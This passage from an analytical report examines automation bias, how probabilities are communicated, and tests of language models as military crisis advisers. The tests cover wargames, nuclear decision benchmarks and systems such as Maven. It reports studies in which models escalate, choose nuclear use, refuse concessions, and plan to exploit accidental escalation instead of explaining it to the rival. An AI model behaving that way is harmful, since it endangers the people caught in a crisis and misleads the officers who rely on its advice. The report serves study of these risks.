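Numbers worked less well when the professionals had to produce the estimates. Friedman and colleagues asked the group of 208 for the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages had error scores 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, though other ways of converting the phrases into numbers cut the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent. Those using percentages also chose more extreme values, on average 26 points from 50 per cent, compared with 19 for those using phrases. Among the better half of the estimators, the two groups did not differ significantly.

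*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on about 63,000 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, all NATO members or partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, since statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 an official would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

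These were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence. Friedman cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. Careful work and review may therefore correct much of the overconfidence, but there may be little time for either in a crisis.

### A display that reads "62% risk"

On this evidence, a command has no good reason to hide the number, but it has reason to worry about whether officers know what the number refers to. "62% risk" does not specify the event or the period. An officer who takes it to mean war this week, when the forecast is for a border incident within three months, will misread it badly however good the forecast is.

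The second digit of a probability is mostly uninformative. A developer would need about 2,400 forecasts to show that they come true 62 per cent of the time rather than 60, and the difference rarely affects the decision. In the example at the start of the report, the step with less downside was worth taking above 5 per cent and the one with more became the better choice above 45 per cent, so 55, 62 and 70 per cent all lead to the same choice. The display would be more useful if it showed those thresholds beside a rounded figure.

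The wording of the question can also mislead. Friedman asked some officials to judge a statement and others to judge its opposite, for example that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, or that it had killed fewer. The two average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A screen that asks only about "risk of attack" therefore nudges its readers towards expecting one. A screen that shows 20 per cent for preparing an attack, 45 for fearing one and 35 for a routine exercise also reminds them that the opponent may be afraid.

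Friedman advises officials who feel 90 per cent certain to treat the probability as closer to 60 per cent. This is good advice for human hunches, including those of colleagues, but applying it to a well-calibrated tool's forecast would make the forecast less accurate. Officials therefore need to know whether the 62 per cent came from a tested model or an analyst's judgement, and how often similar forecasts came true.

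A word beside the number may still help if people understand it. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built lists of probability phrases from evidence about how people interpret each one. Readers understood these lists better than the official ones used by American and British intelligence.

### Remedies for automation bias

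Many proposals would have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This makes disagreement visible and leaves a record of who was right. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether it also reduces errors, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. Some cadets still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The method could also make people stick to a bad first guess, which is a real danger with officials who are wrong 43 per cent of the time when they feel 90 per cent sure.

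Showing uncertainty has better support, at least when the contrary evidence is on the same screen. Skitka's students made sensible choices when they could see both readings and the reliability of each. But the students in the simulator already knew that the aid could make mistakes and the gauges could not, and this did little to make them check. A general warning that "this system can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to help much.

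Explanations produced mixed results. In *Black Box Warfare* they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's advice. Lower aversion is an improvement only if the advice is good, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong target would do harm. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, Conti and Romeo's (2025) review of research on automation bias in work with AI found that the most effective designs make people check the output themselves, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring software in which it helped to show ratings on several factors rather than a single overall score.

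Training can make people less likely to follow false prompts. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka gave 144 students ordinary instructions, an order to verify every prompt, or a short lesson on the two kinds of error. Of six false prompts, students followed 3.8 on average after the ordinary instructions, 3.3 after the order and 2.6 after the lesson. Only the lesson had a reliable effect, and it did not reduce missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt on the screen did not help.

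None of those students practised with deliberate machine errors. Such practice could plausibly help, because people check an aid more when its accuracy varies. But *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* cites research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. If a course shows a wrong answer in one case in five and the real tool errs in one in a hundred, graduates may learn to ignore the tool. Trainers would have to tell them the tool's true error rate and keep the rare failures realistic.

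Brief training in probability helps officials, but only to a limited extent. Friedman showed some officials a summary of earlier participants' overconfidence, which took about two minutes to read. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They still did worse than someone who always answered "50 per cent". Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

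Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs in the 144-student experiment did no better than people working alone, both when the aid failed to announce an event and when it gave a false prompt. The students missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss only about 10 per cent. The pairs missed far more than that, probably because both partners relied on the same aid. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve. The experiment is not evidence against using a second reader who works from the original reports without seeing the machine's answer.

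More time should help, but these experiments give only indirect evidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched to follow AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so we can't separate the two effects. The students who weighed the engine fire on paper were under no time pressure and showed no overall bias, but they also had all the evidence in front of them. Extra time would do little for an officer who has nothing to check the advice against, and missile warning allows no extra time.

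### The power to reject advice

The students in Skitka's simulator followed about two in three of the aid's false prompts, even though they could reject any prompt, knew that the aid made mistakes, and had perfect evidence on the same screen. The experiment directly tests the answer that armed forces often give to worries about automation bias, which is that a human makes the final decision.

Reminding people of their responsibility doesn't reliably reduce automation bias. Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they were accountable did not produce that feeling. BrainFacts reports that in hiring, stressing that the final decision was the user's did not help either.

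Besides permission, an officer needs time to refuse, a separate source of information, another option and superiors who will not punish a refusal that turns out badly. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can cause the error if its procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), such systems increase the number of targets and the speed of attack. An officer may keep the same authority on paper but have fewer minutes for each decision.

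The system may also have narrowed the options before the officer sees them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that a system shapes the decision even where a person formally authorises the use of force. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes AI-enabled workflows that determine which options reach a commander. For example, a commander shown only three strike plans can reject any of them but cannot choose a telephone call that was left off the list.

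To test whether officers' power to refuse a tool's recommendations is real, a command would have to insert known errors during exercises and record how many each officer stops and how many sound recommendations each one rejects. Counting refusals would not be enough. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong. An officer who checks carefully and rejects exactly those 5 has the same 5 per cent refusal rate as one who rejects 5 at random to look independent, but the second officer has only about a one in four chance of catching any of the errors.

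## Language models tested as crisis advisers

A commander whose staff presents only strike plans could ask a language model for alternatives. These models generate text one word at a time, choosing each from a range of likely words. They can therefore propose options that nobody stored in advance, which the OPGEN program of 1979 could not. Such an adviser is useful only if its proposals are sound and stay much the same when an officer asks again. Researchers have mostly measured how aggressive and consistent the models are, because that is easier than measuring whether a proposal would calm a crisis.

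### Eight nations, 14 days and 27 actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model play all eight invented nations in each simulation. Every day for 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from messages and negotiations to a full nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences, and all the nations read the summary before the next day. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

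A de-escalatory action scored −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. The models did not see these scores. All five escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days from any starting point. With GPT-3.5, the average daily score per nation in the quiet world rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, scores rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps. Average scores ended higher than they began for every combination of model and starting point, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for early escalation that never reversed than for steady escalation towards war.

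The scoring makes a positive total likely. It takes 30 de-escalatory acts to cancel the points from one nuclear strike, and a player who chose evenly among the six levels would average 17 points per action. A low average can also coincide with the most dangerous behaviour. In the quiet world, Llama-2-Chat had the lowest mean score, 4.4, even though it took about four nuclear actions in its ten runs. GPT-4 never used violence there but scored 9.8. Llama-2-Chat's score was low partly because it took only about a third as many actions as GPT-4.

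One of the five, GPT-4-Base, lacked the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions in the quiet world were nuclear, and its reasoning for one attack included "We have it! Let's use it." That model is unlikely to be deployed as an adviser, but the result suggests that the other models' restraint came largely from training that a user can partly undo.

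In the experiment, the models acted as governments, and nobody could refuse their choices. Some of the nations were also instructed to change the world order, which gave them reasons to quarrel. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They suggest that one possible reason the models escalated is that scholars of international relations have written more about how nations escalate than about how they de-escalate.

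### Asking for de-escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argued that calls to restrict the models were premature. They replayed the quiet-world scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that any user could make. One lowered the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The others added about 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

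| Version | Mean escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Summary of escalation theory added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Asked to balance aims against unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Asked for de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | −57% |

The theory summary came from a RAND review for military planners and included the warning that adversaries may see offensive weapons as threatening. It barely helped, but having the model write its own de-escalation strategies before each move helped far more. Violent actions fell by over 80 per cent, and there were no nuclear actions, compared with about six across ten runs before. The nations still escalated, but more slowly, and their average escalation on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

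Lower temperature works in a different way. If a model would choose an option with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T its probability is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model chooses talks (−2) 90 per cent of the time and a violent attack (28) 10 per cent of the time, for an average score of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of an attack falls to

0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.01/0.82 ≈ 1.2 per cent,

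and the average score falls to −1.6. But if the model would attack 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1, lowering it to 0.5 raises that to 69 per cent. Low temperature makes a model stick to its favourite option, so it reduces escalation only when the favourite is peaceful.

Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations still met their aims. A nation that responded to an invasion only with peace talks would get the best possible score for each action. The result shows that the model followed an instruction to be less aggressive, but advice is better only if it lowers the expected loss, including what a country loses by giving way to a real attacker. The prompt about unintended reactions comes closer to this standard because it takes the nation's objectives into account, although it reduced the score by only half as much.

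### Orders to win, deadlines and accidents

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

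The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. Eight of the available options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up 7 per cent of choices. A staff that wants a model to propose ways out of a crisis has reason to worry, because some ways out require concessions.

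GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Still, crises usually involve time pressure, and a command that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it the most restrained of the three models.

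Payne also built in accidents, in which the game, with a small probability, replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was not deliberate. In several of Payne's examples, the models planned to exploit the mistake rather than contact the rival and explain. Gemini reasoned that its accident made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this reputation to keep captured territory. Payne does not count such cases, so it is unclear how common they were. Two of the three all-out wars began when GPT-5.2 chose a severe step just short of total war and an accident escalated it.

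Other games ended more peacefully. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with AI players who wrote their own moves and set their own agendas. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes. The simulations in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, most often ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining after severe damage.

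League and Dawson suspect that the objective causes the escalation. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit they cannot tell which explanation is right.

Another experiment suggests that whether a language model launches a nuclear strike depends on both the model and the situation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same instruction to win a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the sides were level, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs in English and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. When Opus could win only by launching, it did so in 90 per cent of runs.

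A language model used as a military adviser will always have some objective in its prompt. An officer who writes "resolve the dispute on our terms" has given a high value to winning and a low value to avoiding war, much as the officers of 1976 did when they set their weights. A colleague can see the weights in a decision tree and object to them, but may not notice them in a prompt, where a single phrase can imply them.

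Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. Matlin lists escalation through adjudication as one failure, which can arise when a model decides what happens after each move. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the adjudicator in every simulation, and it was also the most escalatory of their safety-trained models. They did not expect this choice of adjudicator to affect the results much. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, and these games seem better suited to that than to predicting how governments behave.

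### Five answers to the same question

The largest test so far used single questions instead of long games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state to take one of five actions: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

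The share of answers involving nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7). Almost all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, which counts any nuclear use by either side over a whole game.

The repeated runs show how stable the advice was:

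| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Five identical answers are a demanding standard, so agreement on 43 per cent of prompts is better than it sounds. A model that gave its most common answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt would also give five identical answers on only about 43 per cent of them (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). It would, however, give the same answer at least four times out of five on about 82 per cent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. Answers to some prompts must therefore have varied much more than answers to others. For 11 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended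 no escalation in one run and a nuclear threat or strike in another.

A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. Restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to arms control, where Gemini and GLM declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. This matters for de-escalation because a mutual pull-back resembles an arms agreement more than a choice of weapons.

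The fixed answers make it easy to compare hundreds of thousands of replies, but they leave out most of what a de-escalation adviser does. "No escalation" covers both doing nothing and sending an envoy. The list doesn't include sending a private signal, consulting allies or requesting more information. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and mostly proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

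The benchmark also has no correct answers to score against, and no human experts answered the same questions. A nuclear threat might be the best advice in some scenarios, so a rate of 8 per cent is not necessarily better than one of 23 per cent. Scale AI built the benchmark with the think tank CSIS, and its summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), warns against using the benchmark to rank models for nuclear decision support.

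### Which country is asking, and in which language

In the benchmark, the models' recommendations depended more on which country they advised than on the wording of the question. In otherwise identical situations, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because governments have different nuclear doctrines and the models often cited them. For example, a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

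Even a defensible difference in how the model plays the two countries could distort a warning tool's estimates. Suppose an American staff used the model to play both sides of a stand-off with North Korea and treated the shares of its answers as probabilities. If the staff assigned a loss of 50 to a nuclear threat, the expected loss from one would be about 5 when the model played the United States and 15.5 when it played North Korea, before anyone entered any facts about the crisis. A staff worried about misreading a frightened opponent would therefore have included its own suspicion of that opponent in the calculation.

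The researchers also tested framing by adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. When the strike was tactical instead of strategic, only DeepSeek's rate changed significantly. The survival sentence always appeared with the strike sentence, so their effects can't be separated.

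Touchent found that language could also affect whether a model launched. When the player was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. To check that the translation was not responsible, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model was told to reason in. It then launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English itself raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every run whatever the language. With a model like Sonnet, though, American and Japanese officers facing the same crisis could get different advice if they asked in their own languages.

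Of these tests, an informal one from November 2026 used the newest models. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the strike would kill Americans, but it struck in 13 of 32 runs when the victims would be French and in 27 of 32 when they would be Chinese. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

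These gaps are too large to be due to chance, though they come from one scenario on a personal website. Fitoussi did not find the pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same company, and found it only weakly in Haiku 5.5. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi struck most of the time regardless of nationality. A command therefore cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another from the same company or for its successor, and would have to repeat its tests with every update.

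### Models beside human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which most of these experiments do not do. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a game simulating a crisis near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. After the first move, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The players then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

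The models and the experts both changed their responses according to China's aims, which is encouraging. However, the briefing told them those aims, and in a real crisis they are the hardest thing to find out. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the autonomous weapon for targeting, but all three models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon.

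An instruction to avoid escalation did not always help. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's orders to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models became less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". The orders put protecting American lives first, limiting damage to the ships second and avoiding escalation third. The first two priorities could justify shooting, whereas the request added in Elbaum and Panter's test was only about de-escalation.

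The simulated teams also rarely disagreed with each other, even when the prompt told them to. The researchers described all the players as strict pacifists in one test and as aggressive sociopaths in another, but the teams' actions did not differ significantly. A staff could not have used these models to explore how a frightened government and an aggressive one might react to the same patrol. The newer models Payne tested described their rivals as having different characters, so this weakness may have lessened.

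*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six more recent models with teams of students in four simulations, three of which had a second round. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The second-round agreement was about what chance would produce, since each choice had three to six options and random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

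Students are not the standard for good advice, so the models' disagreement with them does not prove the models wrong. The students and every model chose more severe actions in the second round. But the models' explanations still emphasized stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so an officer who read only the explanation could easily have mistaken a harsher recommendation for a cautious one.

### What averaging repairs

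A decision tree needs a probability for each branch, such as the chance that an opponent will pull back in response to a pull-back. Payne's experiment came closest to testing such estimates, because the models had to predict the rival's next move. In open-ended games, their forecasts missed by an average of 85 to 149 points on an escalation ladder that reached 1,000. Under a deadline, they sometimes predicted restraint just before a nuclear attack, because the rival had been restrained until then.

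A tool would more likely use advice written in ordinary prose, which also varies. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written recommendations in a similar Taiwan crisis, 20 times for each simulation. They scored how far the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping in synonyms typically scores 0.08, and they took 0.25 as a sign of a real difference. All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some pairs of plans had almost nothing in common. With the temperature at zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than random sampling had.

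In the running example, suppose an officer asks a model for the chance of a crisis and five runs return 2, 4, 8, 12 and 14 per cent. The minor step is worth taking above 5 per cent, so two of the five answers support doing nothing and three support acting. At those rates, two officers who each ran the model once would get conflicting advice 48 per cent of the time. If the model supplied probabilities for several branches of the tree, each would vary from run to run.

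The average of the five is 8 per cent, and an average over many runs would be far steadier than any one answer. But it may still be wrong. Let b be the model's lasting bias, w the spread between different wordings of the question and r the spread between runs of the same wording. With W wordings and R runs of each,

expected squared error = b² + w²/W + r²/(W × R).

Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 3 per cent and the model's average answer over all wordings is 8 per cent, so b is 5 percentage points. Let w be 6, and let r be 4.6, as in the five answers above.

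| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One run | 9.0 |
| 100 runs of one wording | 7.8 |
| 10 runs of each of 10 wordings | 5.4 |
| Unlimited wordings and runs | 5.0 |

Running one prompt wording a hundred times hardly improves a language model's forecast, because every run shares whatever error the wording causes. Spreading the hundred runs over ten wordings removes most of the scatter, but averaging does not remove the bias, so the staff would still take the minor de-escalation step needlessly. Only a long record of past forecasts and outcomes could reveal the bias.

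A majority vote among recommendations has the same weakness. If a model recommends one of two options 60 per cent of the time, the majority of five runs will recommend it 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 runs 98 per cent of the time. This helps only if that option is the right one. The vote share is also easy to misread. If three runs in five recommend a nuclear threat, that does not mean a threat has a 60 per cent chance of working, or that the opponent has a 60 per cent chance of making one.

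Averaging can even introduce an error when one branch follows another. Suppose half the runs treat the opponent as frightened. They put the chance that it will mobilise in reply to a naval patrol at 80 per cent, and the chance that mobilisation will lead to fighting at 80 per cent as well. The other half treat it as calm and give 10 per cent for each. Averaging each branch separately gives 45 per cent twice, so the chance of fighting appears to be

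0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20 per cent.

Averaging the complete paths gives

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1)/2 ≈ 33 per cent.

If the two readings of the opponent are equally likely, the second figure is correct, because the fear that makes mobilisation likely also makes fighting likely. If fighting would bring a loss of 50, the expected loss from the patrol is about 16 rather than 10. Before sending the ships, the officer most needs to know that the runs differ on whether the other side is afraid, and even the correct average does not show this.

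## AI in today's command systems and the limits set on nuclear use

The US armed forces were installing AI in their headquarters while researchers tested language models in invented crises. They use it mostly to find targets, analyse intelligence and plan operations. The limits that governments have announced mainly concern the much rarer decision of whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Maven and comparable systems

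The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that American forces used in the war on Iran. It combines data and intelligence from many systems and recommends targets to staffs and commanders. A five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defense secretary had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal, permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year.

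Maven has also spread beyond targeting. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Using a single system is convenient, but staff who rely on it can no longer notice when two systems disagree.

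Other uses are still trials or plans. During the war, technical experts working beside the operators of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, prototyped dozens of applications, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The Coast Guard wants Maven but has so far only included it in a plan, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

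*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes similar tools among American allies and partners. Israel's Gospel system uses data from drones, satellites and sensors to inform targeting decisions, and its Lavender system looks for patterns of behaviour that may identify a combatant. Ukrainian forces use AI platforms that suggest targets and predict supply needs. Denmark is at an earlier stage. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that it use more AI in command, but they warn of automation bias and the risk that officers will have too much data to oversee the machine properly.

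The evidence on China is weaker. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds signs of AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, but relies largely on technical journals, the press and industry reports because the Chinese government publishes little about its nuclear command. Russia's official statements concern human control and do not describe the software its commanders use.

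### AI in nuclear warning and command

According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), software helps detect and track possible launches in American missile warning, and people interpret the results. AI could take over more of the work of sorting this data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither is publicly known to be in service.

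Officials have described AI in nuclear command only in general terms. The head of Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this testimony. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They cite NC3 cybersecurity as one area of progress. Both accounts can be true, since a command can depend on AI to sort data without using it to assess an attack.

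No publicly known system is tasked with warning that a crisis may be escalating unintentionally or with proposing ways to calm it. A secret one may exist, but the officials who promote military AI talk about targets, logistics and speed.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before launch by sabotage, cyberattack or air strike. It argues that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict a launch. Such a system is the closest counterpart to a warning of unintended escalation and would use many of the same signs, but its purpose is almost the opposite. If a frightened government dispersed its missiles, a launch forecast could prompt a strike, whereas a warning that the two sides were misreading each other could prompt a telephone call. The article infers much of this from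 contracts, documents and officials' remarks, so it is better evidence of what the military wants than of what the software can do.

### Seven commitments to human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. Israel and North Korea are not on its list.

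| State | Operative words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Report to the same conference |
| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | White paper, November 2025 |
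| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 |
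| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Reply to a UN resolution |

In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their countries should keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. But Saalman points out that China's white paper a year later went back to the broader phrase "relevant" weapons systems and did not name nuclear weapons. The broader phrase could cover more weapons, but it lets China decide which ones are relevant.

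The governments also disagree on wording. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes putting that phrase in international agreements because international law does not define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

American law is narrower than some of these promises. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which applies after the president has decided. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would ban the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch and require rules for testing and human oversight of AI in weapons, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who voted against the bill in committee for other reasons, called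 its provisions the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

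In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went a little further in resolution 80/23, which Kimball quotes. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that command systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not binding on those states.

### What happens before the decision

Most of these rules apply when someone decides to use a nuclear weapon or carries out that decision. By then, software may already have shaped the leader's view of the situation and the options. Kimball worries that a president with minutes to act could receive a list of responses devised by algorithms. Isabelle Williams adds in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI could influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions.

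The American, British and French promise covers actions "critical to informing" a decision, so its wording includes the assessment. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have not defined which specific actions must stay under human oversight. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns a person who selects and authorises targets for a weapon. An officer who forwards an AI assessment after a quick glance might satisfy the promise as currently worded.

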